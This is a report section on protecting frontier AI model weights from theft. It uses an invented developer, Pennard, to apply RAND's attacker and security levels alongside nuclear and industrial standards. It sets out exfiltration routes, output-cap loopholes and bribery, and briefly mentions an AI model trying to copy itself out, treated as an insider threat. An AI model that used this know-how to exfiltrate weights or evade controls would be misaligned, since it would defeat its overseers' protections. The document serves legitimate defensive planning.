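Before seeing any estimates, Pennard's board decides how large a chance of attack it will leave uncovered for each model. It chooses a stricter limit for the research model because its theft would do more harm. The analysts then estimate how likely an operation of each size is. All the figures are invented.

| | Production model | Research model |
|---|---|---|
| Largest chance of attack the board will leave uncovered | 10% | 2% |
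| Chance of an OC3 operation within a year | 40% | 60% |
| Chance of an OC4 operation within a year | 3% | 25% |
| Chance of an OC5 operation within a year | Below 0.1% | 1% |
| Warranted level | OC3 | OC4 |

The production model warrants protection against OC3 attackers. Gangs and dishonest employees have good reasons to steal it, while a leading agency could get most of the benefit from an open model without committing 100 people for a year. The research model warrants protection against OC4 attackers because several agencies would want it and one of them may well try to steal it.

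A real company's estimates would hardly be more certain than these, but writing them down shows where a small change would alter the answer. The 3 per cent chance of an OC4 operation against the production model would have been unacceptable under the stricter limit, so the harm matters as much as the attackers' interest. Pennard only narrowly excludes OC5 from the research model's level, because the model would warrant OC5 if the true chance were 3 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

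The estimates leave out Pennard's defences and treat every attempt as if it would succeed. The IAEA insists on this when a government decides which attackers to plan for. Its reason is that if existing defences justify taking an attacker off the list, the operator may later remove those defences because no attacker on the list requires them. Suppose Pennard ruled out gangs because its staff log in with hardware security keys. A manager looking for savings could then get rid of the keys, since the threat model would no longer include the attackers they were meant to stop.

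Pennard should also record why it excludes each adversary, as the IAEA recommends, and reconsider the exclusion when new information undermines that reason. For the research model, Pennard would record that two larger companies have more capable models, so an agency planning one of its few OC5 operations would probably target one of those companies instead.

### Checking the description and setting a date

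A category is an approximation, so the next step is to compare it with the people who might actually attack. For the production model, Pennard lists an employee with debts, an extortion gang, and a competitor that might hire investigators. All of them fit OC3. For the research model, it lists two foreign intelligence agencies, one of which has a history of pressuring the relatives of people working abroad. Pennard has staff with family in that agency's country. The level stays at OC4, which already includes human intelligence, but the security team now knows to look first at the risk to those staff.

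The IAEA advises planners to describe each adversary using qualities that could realistically occur together, and warns against simply adding up the most extreme qualities of different attackers. This can conflict with its advice to consider insiders and outsiders working together. Pennard should consider a debt-ridden employee with a state's budget only if a state might recruit that employee, which is possible here.

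The last step is to set a review date. The IAEA recommends reviewing on a fixed cycle, and also whenever the threat changes or there are lessons to learn from an incident. For an AI model, the likely triggers include a test that reveals a new dangerous ability, the release of a comparable open model, and an attempted theft. Pennard will review its production model every six months, and its research model every three months and before any large new round of training, since more training could change what the model can do.

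A review should also look ahead, because some controls for the higher levels take years to obtain. The IAEA allows a government to design a new facility against harsher threats than those in its current assessment, since upgrades cost more once a site is running. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give similar advice to AI companies that expect to need the top two levels. So Pennard records its present level along with a forecast that its next research model will warrant at least OC4 and perhaps OC5.

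### Why the budget comes later

What a foreign agency could do with the research model doesn't depend on the size of Pennard's security team. The finance director might object that a team of 40 can't stop OC4, and may well be right. But if the analysts therefore lowered the warranted level to OC3, it would match what the company can afford, and the board would see no shortfall even though the agency was just as interested as before.

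If the assessment gives OC4, the board can pay for more security, keep the model on fewer machines, delay it, delete it, or knowingly accept the risk. The board won't consider any of these options if the assessment gives OC3 instead. Even honest analysts tend to favour the affordable answer if they know the budget, so it is safest for them to finish and sign the assessment before anyone costs the defence.

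A reasonable objection to this is that nobody should spend more on protecting an asset than the protection is worth. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues tell organisations to weigh the value of their know-how and its potential for misuse against the costs of protecting it. The IAEA even lets a government reduce the assumed strength of the attackers after comparing costs and benefits.

The IAEA's method avoids most of this objection because the government compares costs and benefits only after it has identified every credible adversary and recorded why it excluded the others. The comparison also covers costs and benefits to society, whereas a company's finance director would mainly count the company's own. Pennard can reasonably use cost to choose between responses, but not to change the description of the threat.

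### Different levels for weights and know-how

A developer can choose different levels for different assets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that pursues level 4 for its weights but level 2 for its algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that improve its models. This would be reasonable if the company thought attackers were more likely to target the weights.

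Insights can be extremely valuable to a thief. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research on language models from 2012 to 2023, in which the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, or fell by a factor of about 2.8 (2^(12/8)) each year. A thief who obtained a year's worth of a leading company's insights could therefore train an equally good model with roughly a third of the computing power. But the thief would still need chips, data and skilled engineers, whereas stolen weights are ready to use.

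Protecting insights at level 4 also means restricting how researchers travel, publish and work from home, because an insight may fit into a short conversation. A company whose techniques will be common knowledge within months has little reason to accept those restrictions.

The opposite choice, level 4 for insights and level 2 for weights, would make much less sense. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that weights can reveal some of the innovations behind them, and in setting their levels for insights they assume the weights have matching protection. A company that guarded its researchers' conversations but left the model exposed would still expose some of the same secrets.

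### What three older methods add

Other industries have had to decide which attackers to defend against for much longer than AI companies have. Three of their methods are useful here because each covers something that RAND's scale leaves out.

**Design basis threat.** The IAEA's *Design Basis Threat (DBT)* defines the term as a description of the insiders and outsiders who might try to steal nuclear material or sabotage a site. The operator designs its physical protection against those attackers. The government is responsible for the description and draws on intelligence that the operator may never see. It can give the description to operators and let them work out a defence, or it can keep the description to itself and issue detailed rules. The IAEA recommends considering the first approach for the most dangerous materials, although that approach requires more expertise from both the regulator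 and the operator.

The method also divides responsibility between the operator and the government, which sets a threshold of attacker capability. The operator has to defend against attackers below the threshold, while the government has the main responsibility for those above it, though the operator may have to help. For AI, this could mean that companies defend their weights against operations up to OC4 and the government deals with OC5.

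This arrangement is hard to copy for two reasons. First, a company can't hand a duty to a government that hasn't agreed to take it, so if Pennard writes "OC5 is the government's job" without such an agreement, nobody will be responsible for defending against OC5 attackers. Second, the army can respond when an armed group storms a nuclear plant, but the government may not find out that an intelligence agency has copied a file until long afterwards. The government's help would therefore have to come earlier, for instance through warnings about spies or vetting of staff.

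**ISA/IEC 62443** is a series of international standards for industrial control systems, the computers that run factories and power grids. Its four security levels range from protection against accidental or casual misuse to protection against skilled, highly motivated attackers with extensive resources. These levels are not the same as RAND's, so a supplier's claim to provide "SL3" needs a note on which scale it refers to.

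The standards use each level in three ways. The target level is what the owner decides a part of the system needs. The capability level is what a component can provide if configured correctly. The achieved level is what the installed system actually provides. Suppose Pennard sets a target of level 3 for its storage, buys equipment capable of level 3, and forgets to change the factory password. The achieved level may then be no higher than 1.

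The standards' target level is close to this report's warranted level, and "achieved level" means the same in both the standards and this report. The standards have no funded level, so they can't represent a control that a company has paid for but not yet received. But their capability level is useful for distinguishing between buying the wrong equipment and setting up the right equipment badly. The standards also divide a site into zones with separate targets, much as Pennard sets a separate level for each model.

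**Attack potential.** The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating security products such as smart cards. Evaluators rate the difficulty of an attack by adding up points for the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, opportunity for access, and equipment it requires. In version 3.1 of the evaluation method, an attack that scores 14 to 19 points needs a "moderate" attack potential, and one that scores 20 to 24 needs a "high" one.

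Suppose an attack on one of Pennard's access systems takes an expert (6 points) up to a month (4) with specialised equipment (4). An outsider would also need design documents that Pennard shares only under a confidentiality agreement (3) and access to the machine, which is moderately difficult to get (4). The total is 21, so the attack needs a high attack potential. A Pennard engineer already has the documents and the access, so for them the same attack scores 14 and needs only a moderate attack potential.

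This method usefully supplements RAND's single scale by showing which quality an attacker lacks and what would happen if the attacker acquired it. It works better for checking a particular defence than for choosing a level, because the points measure how difficult an attack is, not whether anyone wants to carry it out. Any attack that takes more than six months also gets the same score for time, so the method doesn't distinguish a one-year OC4 operation from an OC5 operation that lasts several years.

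### Do models that automate AI research warrant OC5 protection?

The procedure is hardest to apply to a model that can do most of the work of AI research. The case for protection against OC5 is strongest for such a model, but that protection is so demanding that people disagree about whether it makes sense to ask for it.

Thiergart, who argues for SL5, co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a cross-industry group of about 40 people that wants American AI companies to have the option of deploying SL5 within three years of her May 2025 talk. She argues that once models do the critical parts of AI research, each improvement helps produce the next, and progress could accelerate very quickly. A developer that fell behind then might never catch up. Models this capable would be among the most valuable resources on earth, so states would have a strong incentive to attack them. Because SL5 requires new infrastructure,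 companies have to begin before the models exist.

This argument fits the procedure. If a theft could do permanent damage, the board should tolerate only a very small chance of it, so even a small risk of an OC5 operation would be unacceptable. If the limit were one in a thousand, for example, Pennard's 1 per cent estimate would be ten times the limit.

Thiergart also argues that strong security would matter even if China had caught up with the United States, because the two sides would have more reason to sabotage each other's models. That is a good reason to secure data centres, but it doesn't support OC5 protection against theft, because a rival that already has an equally good model gains less by stealing another. The case for OC5 protection against theft therefore depends on the developer being far enough ahead that its model is worth stealing.

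Opponents can reply that the protection isn't available. RAND judged in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible". Some of its experts thought the SL3 controls would be enough against every attacker, while others claimed that no system could ever significantly hinder an OC5 operation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include travel restrictions and on-site living quarters among the measures for protecting insights at level 5. Thiergart concedes much of this. She thinks American security clearances are too slow for the industry, strict separation of information would reduce productivity too much, and getting engineers to move to remote sites would be extremely hard.

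A model may still need OC5 protection even if nobody can yet provide it. A better argument against OC5 is that a company pursuing it alone could make a damaging theft more likely. If the restrictions slow its research badly, less careful competitors will overtake it, and the most capable model will end up behind weaker defences. Thiergart's answer is that SL5, unlike the lower levels, requires companies and the government to work together. That cooperation would solve the problem, but a single company can't bring it about.

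Opponents can also question how much a thief would gain. To use an automated researcher, a state needs enough chips to run many copies of it and carry out the experiments they propose. If a shortage of chips limits AI progress, extra researchers, human or automated, will speed it up less. A thief with few chips might gain months instead of a decisive lead, and an agency might prefer to use one of its few OC5 operations elsewhere. This disagreement is the more important one because it affects which level of protection is warranted.

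There has been some progress since 2024 on what security is attainable. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes purpose-built SL5 facilities for running trained models, with one-way data links and mathematically verified components. The design is still a long way from a working building, and it calls for limited connectivity and fixed software. Those limits would suit a research model much less than a finished model that answers questions, because AI research constantly involves writing new code and training new systems. The models with the strongest case for OC5 protection may therefore be the hardest to fit into the facilities that could provide it.

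On balance, a model warrants OC5 protection if it can do most AI research without human help, its developer is clearly ahead, and those likely to steal it have the chips to exploit it. A state would then have a strong reason to make the theft a top priority, and the damage might be impossible to undo. For a model that only makes human researchers faster, or one that several rivals can match, OC4 is easier to justify. If a model warrants OC5 protection but nobody can provide it, the developer should still record OC5 as the level the model needs, then consider delaying the model or seeking the government's help.

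Pennard's research model speeds up human engineers, and two competitors have better ones, so OC4 is the right level for now. If Pennard's next model is better than its competitors' and needs little supervision, neither reason for excluding OC5 will still apply.

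## What does a defence against each level consist of?

Pennard's warranted levels of OC3 and OC4 require an SL3 defence around its production model and an SL4 defence around its research model. RAND lists the controls it estimates to be the minimum for each level and calls the list a benchmark. The lists are cumulative, so a company that claims SL3 also needs everything in SL1 and SL2.

| Level | What RAND expects of the system | Main addition | Independent layers |
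|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | "can likely thwart" amateur attempts | Standard commercial security | No number set |
| SL2 | Can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts | Good practice everywhere; weights only on servers | No number set |
| SL3 | Can likely thwart crime syndicates or insiders | Tight limits on copying, even for trusted staff | Two |
| SL4 | Can likely thwart most standard operations by leading institutions | Limits built into hardware; encryption during use | Four |
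| SL5 | "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority operations | Complete isolation, or sealed devices | Eight |

RAND makes a weaker claim about SL5 than about the lower levels. It expects SL1 and SL3 systems to "likely" stop their attackers, and SL2 and SL4 systems to likely stop "most" of theirs. For SL5, it says only that someone could plausibly make such a claim. So even a company with every SL5 control in place can't cite RAND's definition to say that it will likely stop an OC5 operation.

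A defence that is "likely" to succeed can still fail. A level's list generally omits measures against techniques with a feasibility score of 1, which covers any chance of success up to 20 per cent. An SL3 system can therefore lack a defence against a technique that would work for an OC3 operation up to one time in five, though the technique may be only one step towards obtaining the weights.

### SL1 and SL2: ordinary good practice

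A company can get most of SL1 by renting servers from a large cloud provider and turning on its standard protections. Staff log in with a password and a second check, such as a code on their phone. The company encrypts the weights, restricts them to the relevant groups of employees, keeps a record of who used them, and usually installs software updates within two weeks. It buys firewall and antivirus software rather than building its own, which at this level of investment would be more likely to add vulnerabilities than remove them. RAND considers SL1 insufficient against all but the most trivial attackers.

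An SL2 system has to stop professionals who try common attacks on many companies and need only one attempt to succeed. Its defence consists mostly of ordinary controls applied everywhere. Staff keep the weights only on servers, and the company searches its network for stray copies. For sensitive work, employees log in with a physical security key, which protects them against fake login pages. The company records their actions in a log that nobody can edit. Outside testers try to break in before the company considers the system secure.

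RAND particularly emphasizes gathering the copies of the weights onto a few monitored servers, because many later controls depend on it. If researchers keep weights on their laptops, as Thiergart said some did in 2025, their company fails SL2 no matter how good its firewall is.

SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at this level.

### SL3: limits on trusted staff

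At SL3, the developer has to assume that the attacker already has something unexpected, such as an employee's login, more knowledge of the system than its builders have, or a zero-day (a software flaw that the maker doesn't know about). The main response is to shrink the attack surface, the set of points where someone could try to get in. RAND quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd as saying that against a persistent attacker "the attack surface is the vulnerability".

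For the weights, this means staff can no longer open the file directly. RAND offers three ways to let them work without doing so. The security team can approve a small set of functions, such as one that takes in text and returns text. It has to choose them carefully, because even a function that returns a single weight is dangerous if a script can call it once for every weight in the model. Researchers who need more freedom can run any code on a machine that releases very little data. Those who need unlimited output can work in a room with no network connection, where nobody may bring in or take out a storage device.

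RAND's example numbers for the machine with limited output are inconsistent. RAND suggests keeping the total output below 1 per cent of the weights' size per year, but also mentions a quota of 1 GB a month per researcher and a cap of 50 accounts. Under that quota, one researcher would need more than 80 years to copy a one-terabyte model, but an intruder who controlled all 50 accounts could take 600 GB a year, or 60 per cent of the model.

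The real margin is smaller still. RAND advises developers to assume that the useful size of the weights is at most a tenth of the file size, because a thief can store each number less precisely or take only part of the model. On that assumption, the intruder would have enough after two months, well within the time available to an OC3 operation. A developer should therefore set the total limit first and then divide it among the accounts. For a one-terabyte model, a limit of 1 per cent a year allows each of 50 accounts about 17 MB a month.

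SL3 also limits what any one person can do. At most 50 people may use the isolated room, and at most 20 may make copies of the weights. Each full copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive. Two people must approve any change to sensitive code, so a dishonest engineer can't secretly add a way to get the weights out. Every six months, the company screens staff who have access, and it trains everyone to report suspicious behaviour.

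A defence can't rely mainly on colleagues noticing worrying behaviour, though. RAND cites a US Department of Defense report on employees convicted of taking data. People had noticed such behaviour before the arrest in almost 40 per cent of cases, but in the majority apparently nobody had.

RAND warns that many existing practices break these rules, including the use of popular tools for finding faults in a model or studying how it works, because the tools give their users the full weights. Pennard would have to change how one of its teams adapts the production model for new tasks. The copy at the hospital group is a harder problem, because SL3 rules out access by third-party services and requires matching security from any supplier that could reach sensitive material. Pennard would have to bring the hospital's installation up to SL3, or take the copy back and serve the hospital over the internet.

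### SL4: limits built into hardware

An intelligence agency may hold many zero-days at once. A developer that wants SL4 therefore can't rely on software or general-purpose computers at the points where a failure would expose the weights.

The weights go into a protected setup, which can be a single server or a whole data centre. Every connection to the outside runs through simple, specialised hardware that can pass on requests and answers but can't run new programs. Physical limits, such as low-capacity cables, cap how much data can leave. RAND suggests a cap of 5 per cent of the weights' size per year but says the right figure needs more research. At SL3 such a limit is one option for researchers, while at SL4 it covers every continuous connection.

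RAND's experts argued heatedly about limiting output. Some thought it extremely useful and possible without much harm to legitimate work, while others thought it ineffective and very harmful. How much a limit interferes with legitimate work depends on the product. For a one-terabyte model, a limit of 5 per cent of the model's size a year allows 50 GB of output, or about 1.6 KB a second. At roughly four bytes of text per token, that is about 400 tokens a second, which might be enough for a small research team but not for a popular chatbot.

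A developer could run the chatbot on many protected setups, each with its own copy of the weights and its own cap. But a thief who controlled twenty of them could take a different twentieth of the weights from each and have the whole model within a year. The cap therefore works best for models with few users.

The other large change is to protect the weights while they are in use. A company can easily encrypt weights on a disk or on their way across a network, but a computer has to decrypt them to use them. In confidential computing, the processor does this inside a sealed area that the rest of the machine can't read. RAND wants the sealed area to generate its own key, never release it, and run only code that the developer has audited and signed. That code should be able to return only the model's answer. A paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic on confidential computing for AI also describes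 attestation, a cryptographic proof of which program the machine is running.

RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was the right next step, but the technology wasn't ready for production in 2024, and some of the gaps remained in March 2026. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) notes that memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on the main processor, and that commercial threat models leave out physical attacks. RAND's SL4 list requires protection against physical attacks, so a developer can't meet it just by buying these chips and turning on confidential computing. In an industry survey mentioned by VentureBeat, 75 per cent of organisations were adopting confidential computing, but only 18 per cent had it in production. The survey isn't specific to model weights, so it is weak evidence that AI companies have solved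 this problem.

SL4 also changes how people work. Anyone who wants to change the code around the weights has to wait, for example for 24 hours, so that a spy who has taken over several employees' computers can't propose and approve a change overnight. The company tests the isolation by running software inside the protected setup that constantly tries to send itself out. It vets its investors, since a state could use an investment to put pressure on the company. The security team can veto product decisions.

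### SL5: isolation

One of the two ways RAND allows developers to store weights at SL5 is on a completely isolated network, which it expects them to use for training and for research that needs direct access. Information leaves only rarely, on small encrypted storage devices, after several people have approved it. RAND caps the total at 50 GB a month. For a one-terabyte model, this cap is twelve times the SL4 example, so most of the protection has to come from the people who review each transfer.

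For models in daily use, RAND recommends a sealed device modelled on the hardware security module (HSM), which banks and internet authorities use to hold their most valuable cryptographic keys. The weights would go into the device during setup and never come out. The device would answer questions and allow some fine-tuning, and its circuits would make any other use impossible. RAND thought this far more robust than its other proposals, but in 2024 it knew of no such device. Even a perfect device would not stop customers from using the ordinary interface to train an imitation of the model.

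Many of the remaining SL5 controls close routes that only a top-priority operation would be likely to use:

- The time a computation takes must not depend on the values of the weights, because an attacker could learn something about them by measuring it.
- Engineers prove mathematically that critical hardware behaves as designed.
- The company has no way to recover a lost key, since a recovery process is another way in.
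- Nobody works on the system alone.
- Executives and staff with sensitive access get personal protection, because a state might threaten them.
- If the system breaks down, it stays down until staff can repair it without breaking a security rule.

### What makes layers independent

SL3 requires two independent layers of security, SL4 four and SL5 eight. RAND counts a layer as independent if the security team believes it would hold even if all the others failed completely. Testers attack each layer separately, and if one fails, the company has to treat it as a failure of the whole system's security. Higher levels require more layers because stronger attackers have more zero-days, and each one may remove a layer without warning.

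RAND leaves the choice of layers to the security team, so a company can easily count too many. Suppose Pennard encrypts its weights and also puts them behind a login system. If the login system's administrators can also obtain the key, one stolen administrator account defeats both protections, so Pennard has only one layer. If the key sits in hardware that the administrators can't control, it may have two. Thiergart and colleagues apply the same idea to links between buildings, requiring two encryption devices in a row from different suppliers so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the data.

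Adding layers can help much less when they share a weakness. If an attacker has a chance *p* of defeating each of *n* independent layers, the chance of defeating all of them is *p*^*n*. With an invented *p* of 10 per cent, that is one in 100 for two layers, one in 10,000 for four, and one in 100 million for eight. If there is also a chance *c* that one shared weakness, such as an administrator who controls all the layers, defeats them all at once, the total becomes *c* + (1 − *c*)*p*^*n*. With a *c* of 1 per cent, two layers fail about 2 per cent of the time, and four or eight layers fail about 1 per cent of the time. Pennard would therefore gain almost nothing from adding more than four layers until it had dealt with the administrator's control over them.

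Layers also protect only against attacks that have to pass through them. Eight layers around the main server don't protect a forgotten backup in another building. Similarly, RAND says that money spent on stopping one category of attack, such as hacking, doesn't make up for a weakness to another, such as bribery or burglary.

### Where the experts disagree

RAND's experts largely agreed on the controls for SL1 and SL2. They differed over details at SL3, which some wanted slightly stricter and others slightly looser. They disagreed much more deeply about SL4 and SL5. The most optimistic experts trusted the SL3 controls to stop any attacker, while the most pessimistic thought nothing could seriously hinder OC5.

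If the optimists are right, companies would waste a great deal of money by going beyond SL3. But their view is hard to reconcile with the eight attacks that RAND scored as feasible only for states, since an SL3 system may have no defence designed for them. The scores can't settle the argument, because they come from the same divided group of experts.

If the pessimists are right that nothing can stop an OC5 operation, an SL5 programme can't achieve its purpose. But SL4 could still stop most OC4 operations, which are far more common, so the pessimists' view makes less difference to most developers.

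Experts argued most fiercely about controls that make work slower or less pleasant. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. Restricted interfaces partly ease this dispute, because a researcher who can use a model but not copy it is much less of a risk.

The experts also found it easier to agree on which controls belonged in each list than on which gave the most protection. A developer that skips one SL4 control therefore can't look up how much protection it has lost, and has to find out by testing.

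### Standards for checking a claim

A developer that claims SL3 can't yet back the claim with a certificate. RAND says its benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and it does not appear to have published a separate standard for SL3. The SL3 benchmark refers to outside standards, mainly SP 800-171 from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which contains the US rules for contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified government information. Those rules are only part of the SL3 list, so a contractor could meet all of them and still let its engineers copy a model.

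General security certificates have a similar weakness. In February 2026 the Foundation for American Innovation surveyed several widely used standards, including SP 800-53, ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2, to find where their assumptions do not hold in AI data centres. It looked at assumptions about how systems are built, where a company can enforce its rules, and what its security staff can see.

NIST has started to write guidance for this setting. In the draft SP 800-239, *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) compare AI data centres with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has security guidance. They divide a data centre into zones for computing, storage, outside access and management, then look for threats that the supercomputer guidance doesn't cover. The access zone, for example, has a much larger role in an AI data centre than in a supercomputer.

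The draft covers only the computing environment. Guo and Tomlinson leave the site perimeter, the building, the power and cooling systems, suppliers and staff to a related project. RAND's levels from SL3 upwards depend heavily on several of these, so a company could follow the whole draft and still be vulnerable to a bribed employee. NIST published the draft in July 2026 and took comments until 25 September, and no final version seems to have appeared. The draft is voluntary for companies outside government.

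### Is SL5 possible yet?

RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible", even though it had already left out any solution that needed novel research or might not be feasible. Companies still needed mostly engineering work, such as building the sealed devices for serving models, and help from the national security community. Two efforts have since tried to supply what was missing.

The first is the SL5 Task Force's draft standard of March 2026. The task force concedes on its mission page, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, that the best current practice at AI companies does not reach SL5. It aims for the draft to make SL5 attainable by 2028 or 2029, and a company that had prepared should be able to activate it within six months. The draft begins with items such as buildings and chips, because a company can't add these quickly. An online copy of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026),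 marked as updated in June, lists 43 controls. The task force plans to add many of the ordinary high-security controls in later versions.

The standard is broader than RAND's benchmark, since it also covers sabotage and the theft of research. It treats an AI model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider, although this version has no controls specifically for that case. Engineering alone may not solve the problems that the wider scope adds. Thiergart and colleagues want companies to screen all incoming data for hidden attacks on their models, but they acknowledge that nobody can yet do this reliably against a skilled adversary. They are also unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without the government's help.

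RAND is more optimistic in its August 2026 design for secure inference data centres, which only run finished models. It says these centres "can be implemented today using proven technologies" and recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. But it also asks interested organisations to begin detailed design and prototyping, so "today" refers to the available technology. Someone still has to build a centre and test it against attackers of the right strength. Until then, the design is good evidence that SL5 is a realistic goal for some models, but not that anyone has reached it.

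The dates differ largely because the task force wants to protect a company's research and training as well as its finished models. A finished model is easier to isolate because its weights don't change, the program that runs them doesn't have to, and its traffic consists of short questions and answers. Engineers can build a narrow channel for that traffic, check it thoroughly and block everything else.

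Training involves no customers, so a developer can disconnect it from the internet altogether, but it is harder to secure in almost every other way. Researchers keep writing new code, some of which needs access to the weights, and each new program could hide a way to copy them. Researchers also need to look inside the model when something goes wrong. Thiergart and colleagues propose keeping the weights in enclaves, isolated areas within an already isolated network. Only tested and signed code could run there, and AI models would carry out their research experiments in the wider network outside. An attacker might still combine several permitted operations to extract data that none of them would release alone.

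Training across several sites is harder still. A model learns through repeated small adjustments to its weights, and the sites have to exchange these adjustments. A full set contains one number for every weight, so it can be about as large as the model itself. Under a cap like SL4's 5 per cent a year, sending a set that large would take twenty years. Engineers can shrink the data sent in each exchange, but training requires many exchanges.

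Thiergart and colleagues would confine each enclave to a single building and have staff carry any larger transfers on encrypted drives. They speculate that sites could, for example, exchange adjustments this way once a day, but they accept that training across several sites may be infeasible. It is still unclear whether encryption can secure a long-distance link against a top state. If it can't, a developer that wants SL5 may have to train its most sensitive models in one place.

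## Why must staff, money and time match the chosen level?

A developer that chooses a level has to pay for all of that level's controls, because attackers can choose where to attack. If Pennard bought half of the SL4 controls for its research model, it would get less than half of the protection. An intelligence agency that found the computers well defended could bribe an engineer instead.

Extra layers along a route help the defender, but extra routes help the thief, who needs only one of them to work.

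### The arithmetic of several routes

Suppose an attacker tries five routes to a model's weights: hacking, a stolen login, a supplier, a burglary and a bribed employee. Suppose also that each route has a 10 per cent chance of working.

| What the defender does | Chance that at least one route works |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 − 0.9^5 = 41% |
| Closes one route completely | 1 − 0.9^4 = 34% |
| Halves the chance on all five | 1 − 0.95^5 = 23% |

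Modest improvements on every route lower the risk by 18 percentage points, while perfect protection on one route lowers it by only about 7 and is usually very expensive or impossible.

These results depend on three assumptions. The first is that each route leads all the way to the weights without help from the others. The second is that the routes are independent. If they all depended on one shared weakness, the total chance would be 10 per cent whether or not the defender closed a route. The third is that closing one route doesn't change the chances on the others. A real attacker would probably put the time saved into the remaining four, so closing one would help even less than the table suggests.

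The calculation also assumes that a failed attempt has no consequences. If the attacker instead tries the routes one at a time, and half the failures alert the defender, who then locks the attacker out permanently, the total chance falls from 41 per cent to about 18 per cent. That is a larger reduction than halving the risk on every route would achieve. Monitoring is valuable because it can cover all the routes at once, but it only helps if somebody is on duty to respond.

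Routes are rarely equally likely to work. Suppose bribery has a 40 per cent chance of working and the other four routes still have 10 per cent each. An attacker who can identify the weakest route and tries only that one has a 40 per cent chance of success, even if the defender closes all four of the others. Halving the chance that bribery works would halve the total risk. But once that chance fell below 10 per cent, the attacker would choose another route, and spending more to prevent bribery would not reduce the risk from this attacker.

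Few attackers know a target that well. The example fits an insider, or an agency that has spent months studying the company, much better than it fits an amateur. Most attackers probably fall somewhere between trying everything and going straight to the weakest point. Even so, a company with SL4 hardware and SL2 staff screening has at best an SL2 defence against anyone who tries bribery. It would have done better to spend the money on reaching SL3 everywhere.

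### How an unfunded target does harm

A company that sets a high target anyway, thinking it can only help, can leave the weights less safe than if it had set a lower one. This can happen in four ways.

Ambitious projects can displace basic controls, because engineers usually find confidential computing more interesting than an inventory of old files. If Pennard announced an OC4 target without adding staff, its 40 security people might spend a year piloting confidential computing while the test team's compressed copy of the research model stayed on an ordinary server. RAND generally advises organisations to make one level's controls mature and effective before investing in the next, because cost and effort rise significantly with each level.

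Leaders may also approve riskier models because they believe the defence is better than it is. Frontier safety policies often require a certain level of security before a company can train or deploy more dangerous models. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), since replaced, the chief executive and a designated officer had to confirm that the required safeguards were in place before the company could deploy a model above a danger threshold or continue training it. They had to base this decision on a written report of what the company had implemented. Without such a report, a board can easily mistake the planned level of security for the current one. Pennard's board might see "OC4" in a plan and approve a larger training run, which would put a more dangerous model behind the same OC3 defence.

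Staff may learn to ignore the policy. Suppose the rules require two approvals for every copy of the weights, but Pennard has paid for only one approver. Researchers who wait days for a signature will start sharing logins or keeping private copies, and their managers will tolerate it because the work has to get done. After that, staff are less likely to take the other rules seriously, including the ones that work.

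Finally, the company may test against the wrong attacker. If Pennard hires specialists to imitate an intelligence agency, they may spend the whole budget on a rare hardware attack. The attack will probably succeed, since Pennard has no SL4 hardware, and nobody will have checked whether a caller could persuade the help desk to reset a password. The opposite mistake, which is cheaper and probably more tempting, is to buy an ordinary two-week test, pass it, and count the result as evidence of a defence against OC4.

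These effects are plausible, but no public study seems to have measured any of them at AI companies. The first depends on the budget being fixed. If a high target brings in new money, the company may be able to afford both the pilot and the inventory.

### The case for aiming high

The best argument for ambitious targets is that some controls take years to obtain. Thiergart and colleagues warn that new security features in AI chips take years to develop, and that a company can't gain influence over a manufacturer's plans retroactively. A developer that finishes SL3 before talking to its chip supplier may find that the next generation of chips lacks what SL4 or SL5 requires. Similarly, IAPS found that building security into a data centre from the start is simpler and more cost-effective than adding it later, and that some features have to be there from the start.

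Sella Nevo recommends in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that the United States develop the tools for SL5 before deciding whether to use them. Nevo argues that having this option does not by itself slow AI progress. A company could similarly design a shielded facility now and decide later whether to move its models into it.

A target can also help win a budget. Without one, a security chief who asks for $10 million for shielding has to justify it against every other use of the money. If the board has already accepted that a model needs defence against OC4, the chief can report the shortfall every quarter and ask what the board intends to do about it.

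Matching resources to the chosen level may matter because companies have reasons to spend too little on security. IAPS and Nevo both point out that a company bears only part of the harm from a breach. Nevo adds that a company that invests heavily alone puts itself at a disadvantage against competitors that don't. These pressures are a good reason to set a target above what the company would otherwise pay for, but also a reason to expect the target to go unfunded.

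RAND proposes a compromise: a company should normally finish the lower levels first, but if it needs to climb several levels within a few years, it should identify the higher-level measures that it can't implement quickly and start on those at the same time. This answers most of the objection, provided that the slower measures have their own money and staff, so that they don't compete with the basic controls for either.

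A company may not be able to reach SL5 by adding controls to what it already has. Comer and Young (2026) concluded in a March presentation, *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, that putting controls on general-purpose systems has "limited upside". Their alternative is a special-purpose design with fixed software, no networking and few people on site. A company could therefore complete SL3 and much of SL4 in an ordinary data centre and still have to replace a lot of it for SL5. The staff checks, supplier reviews and inventory of copies would carry over, so the company should still do them first, but it should treat the choice of architecture as one of the slow items. Comer and Young's conclusion comes from slides about a design exercise, so it deserves less weight than a test of finished buildings would.

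An ambitious target is useful if the company can name the next item that will take a long time to complete, the person responsible for it, and the date of the next payment.

### What a company has to pay for

Of the three resources, staff are the easiest to count. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic expected its ASL-3 Security Standard to require "roughly 5-10% of employees" to do security or security-adjacent work. (ASL-3 is the third of its AI Safety Levels.) This seems to be the only public figure of its kind. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticised it as a "vague quantitative estimation" and asked for a quantitative threshold that the security measures themselves must meet. The criticism is fair because headcount measures effort, not results, but the figure is still useful as a rough check. A company that claims a similar defence with 1 per cent of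 its staff in security ought to explain how.

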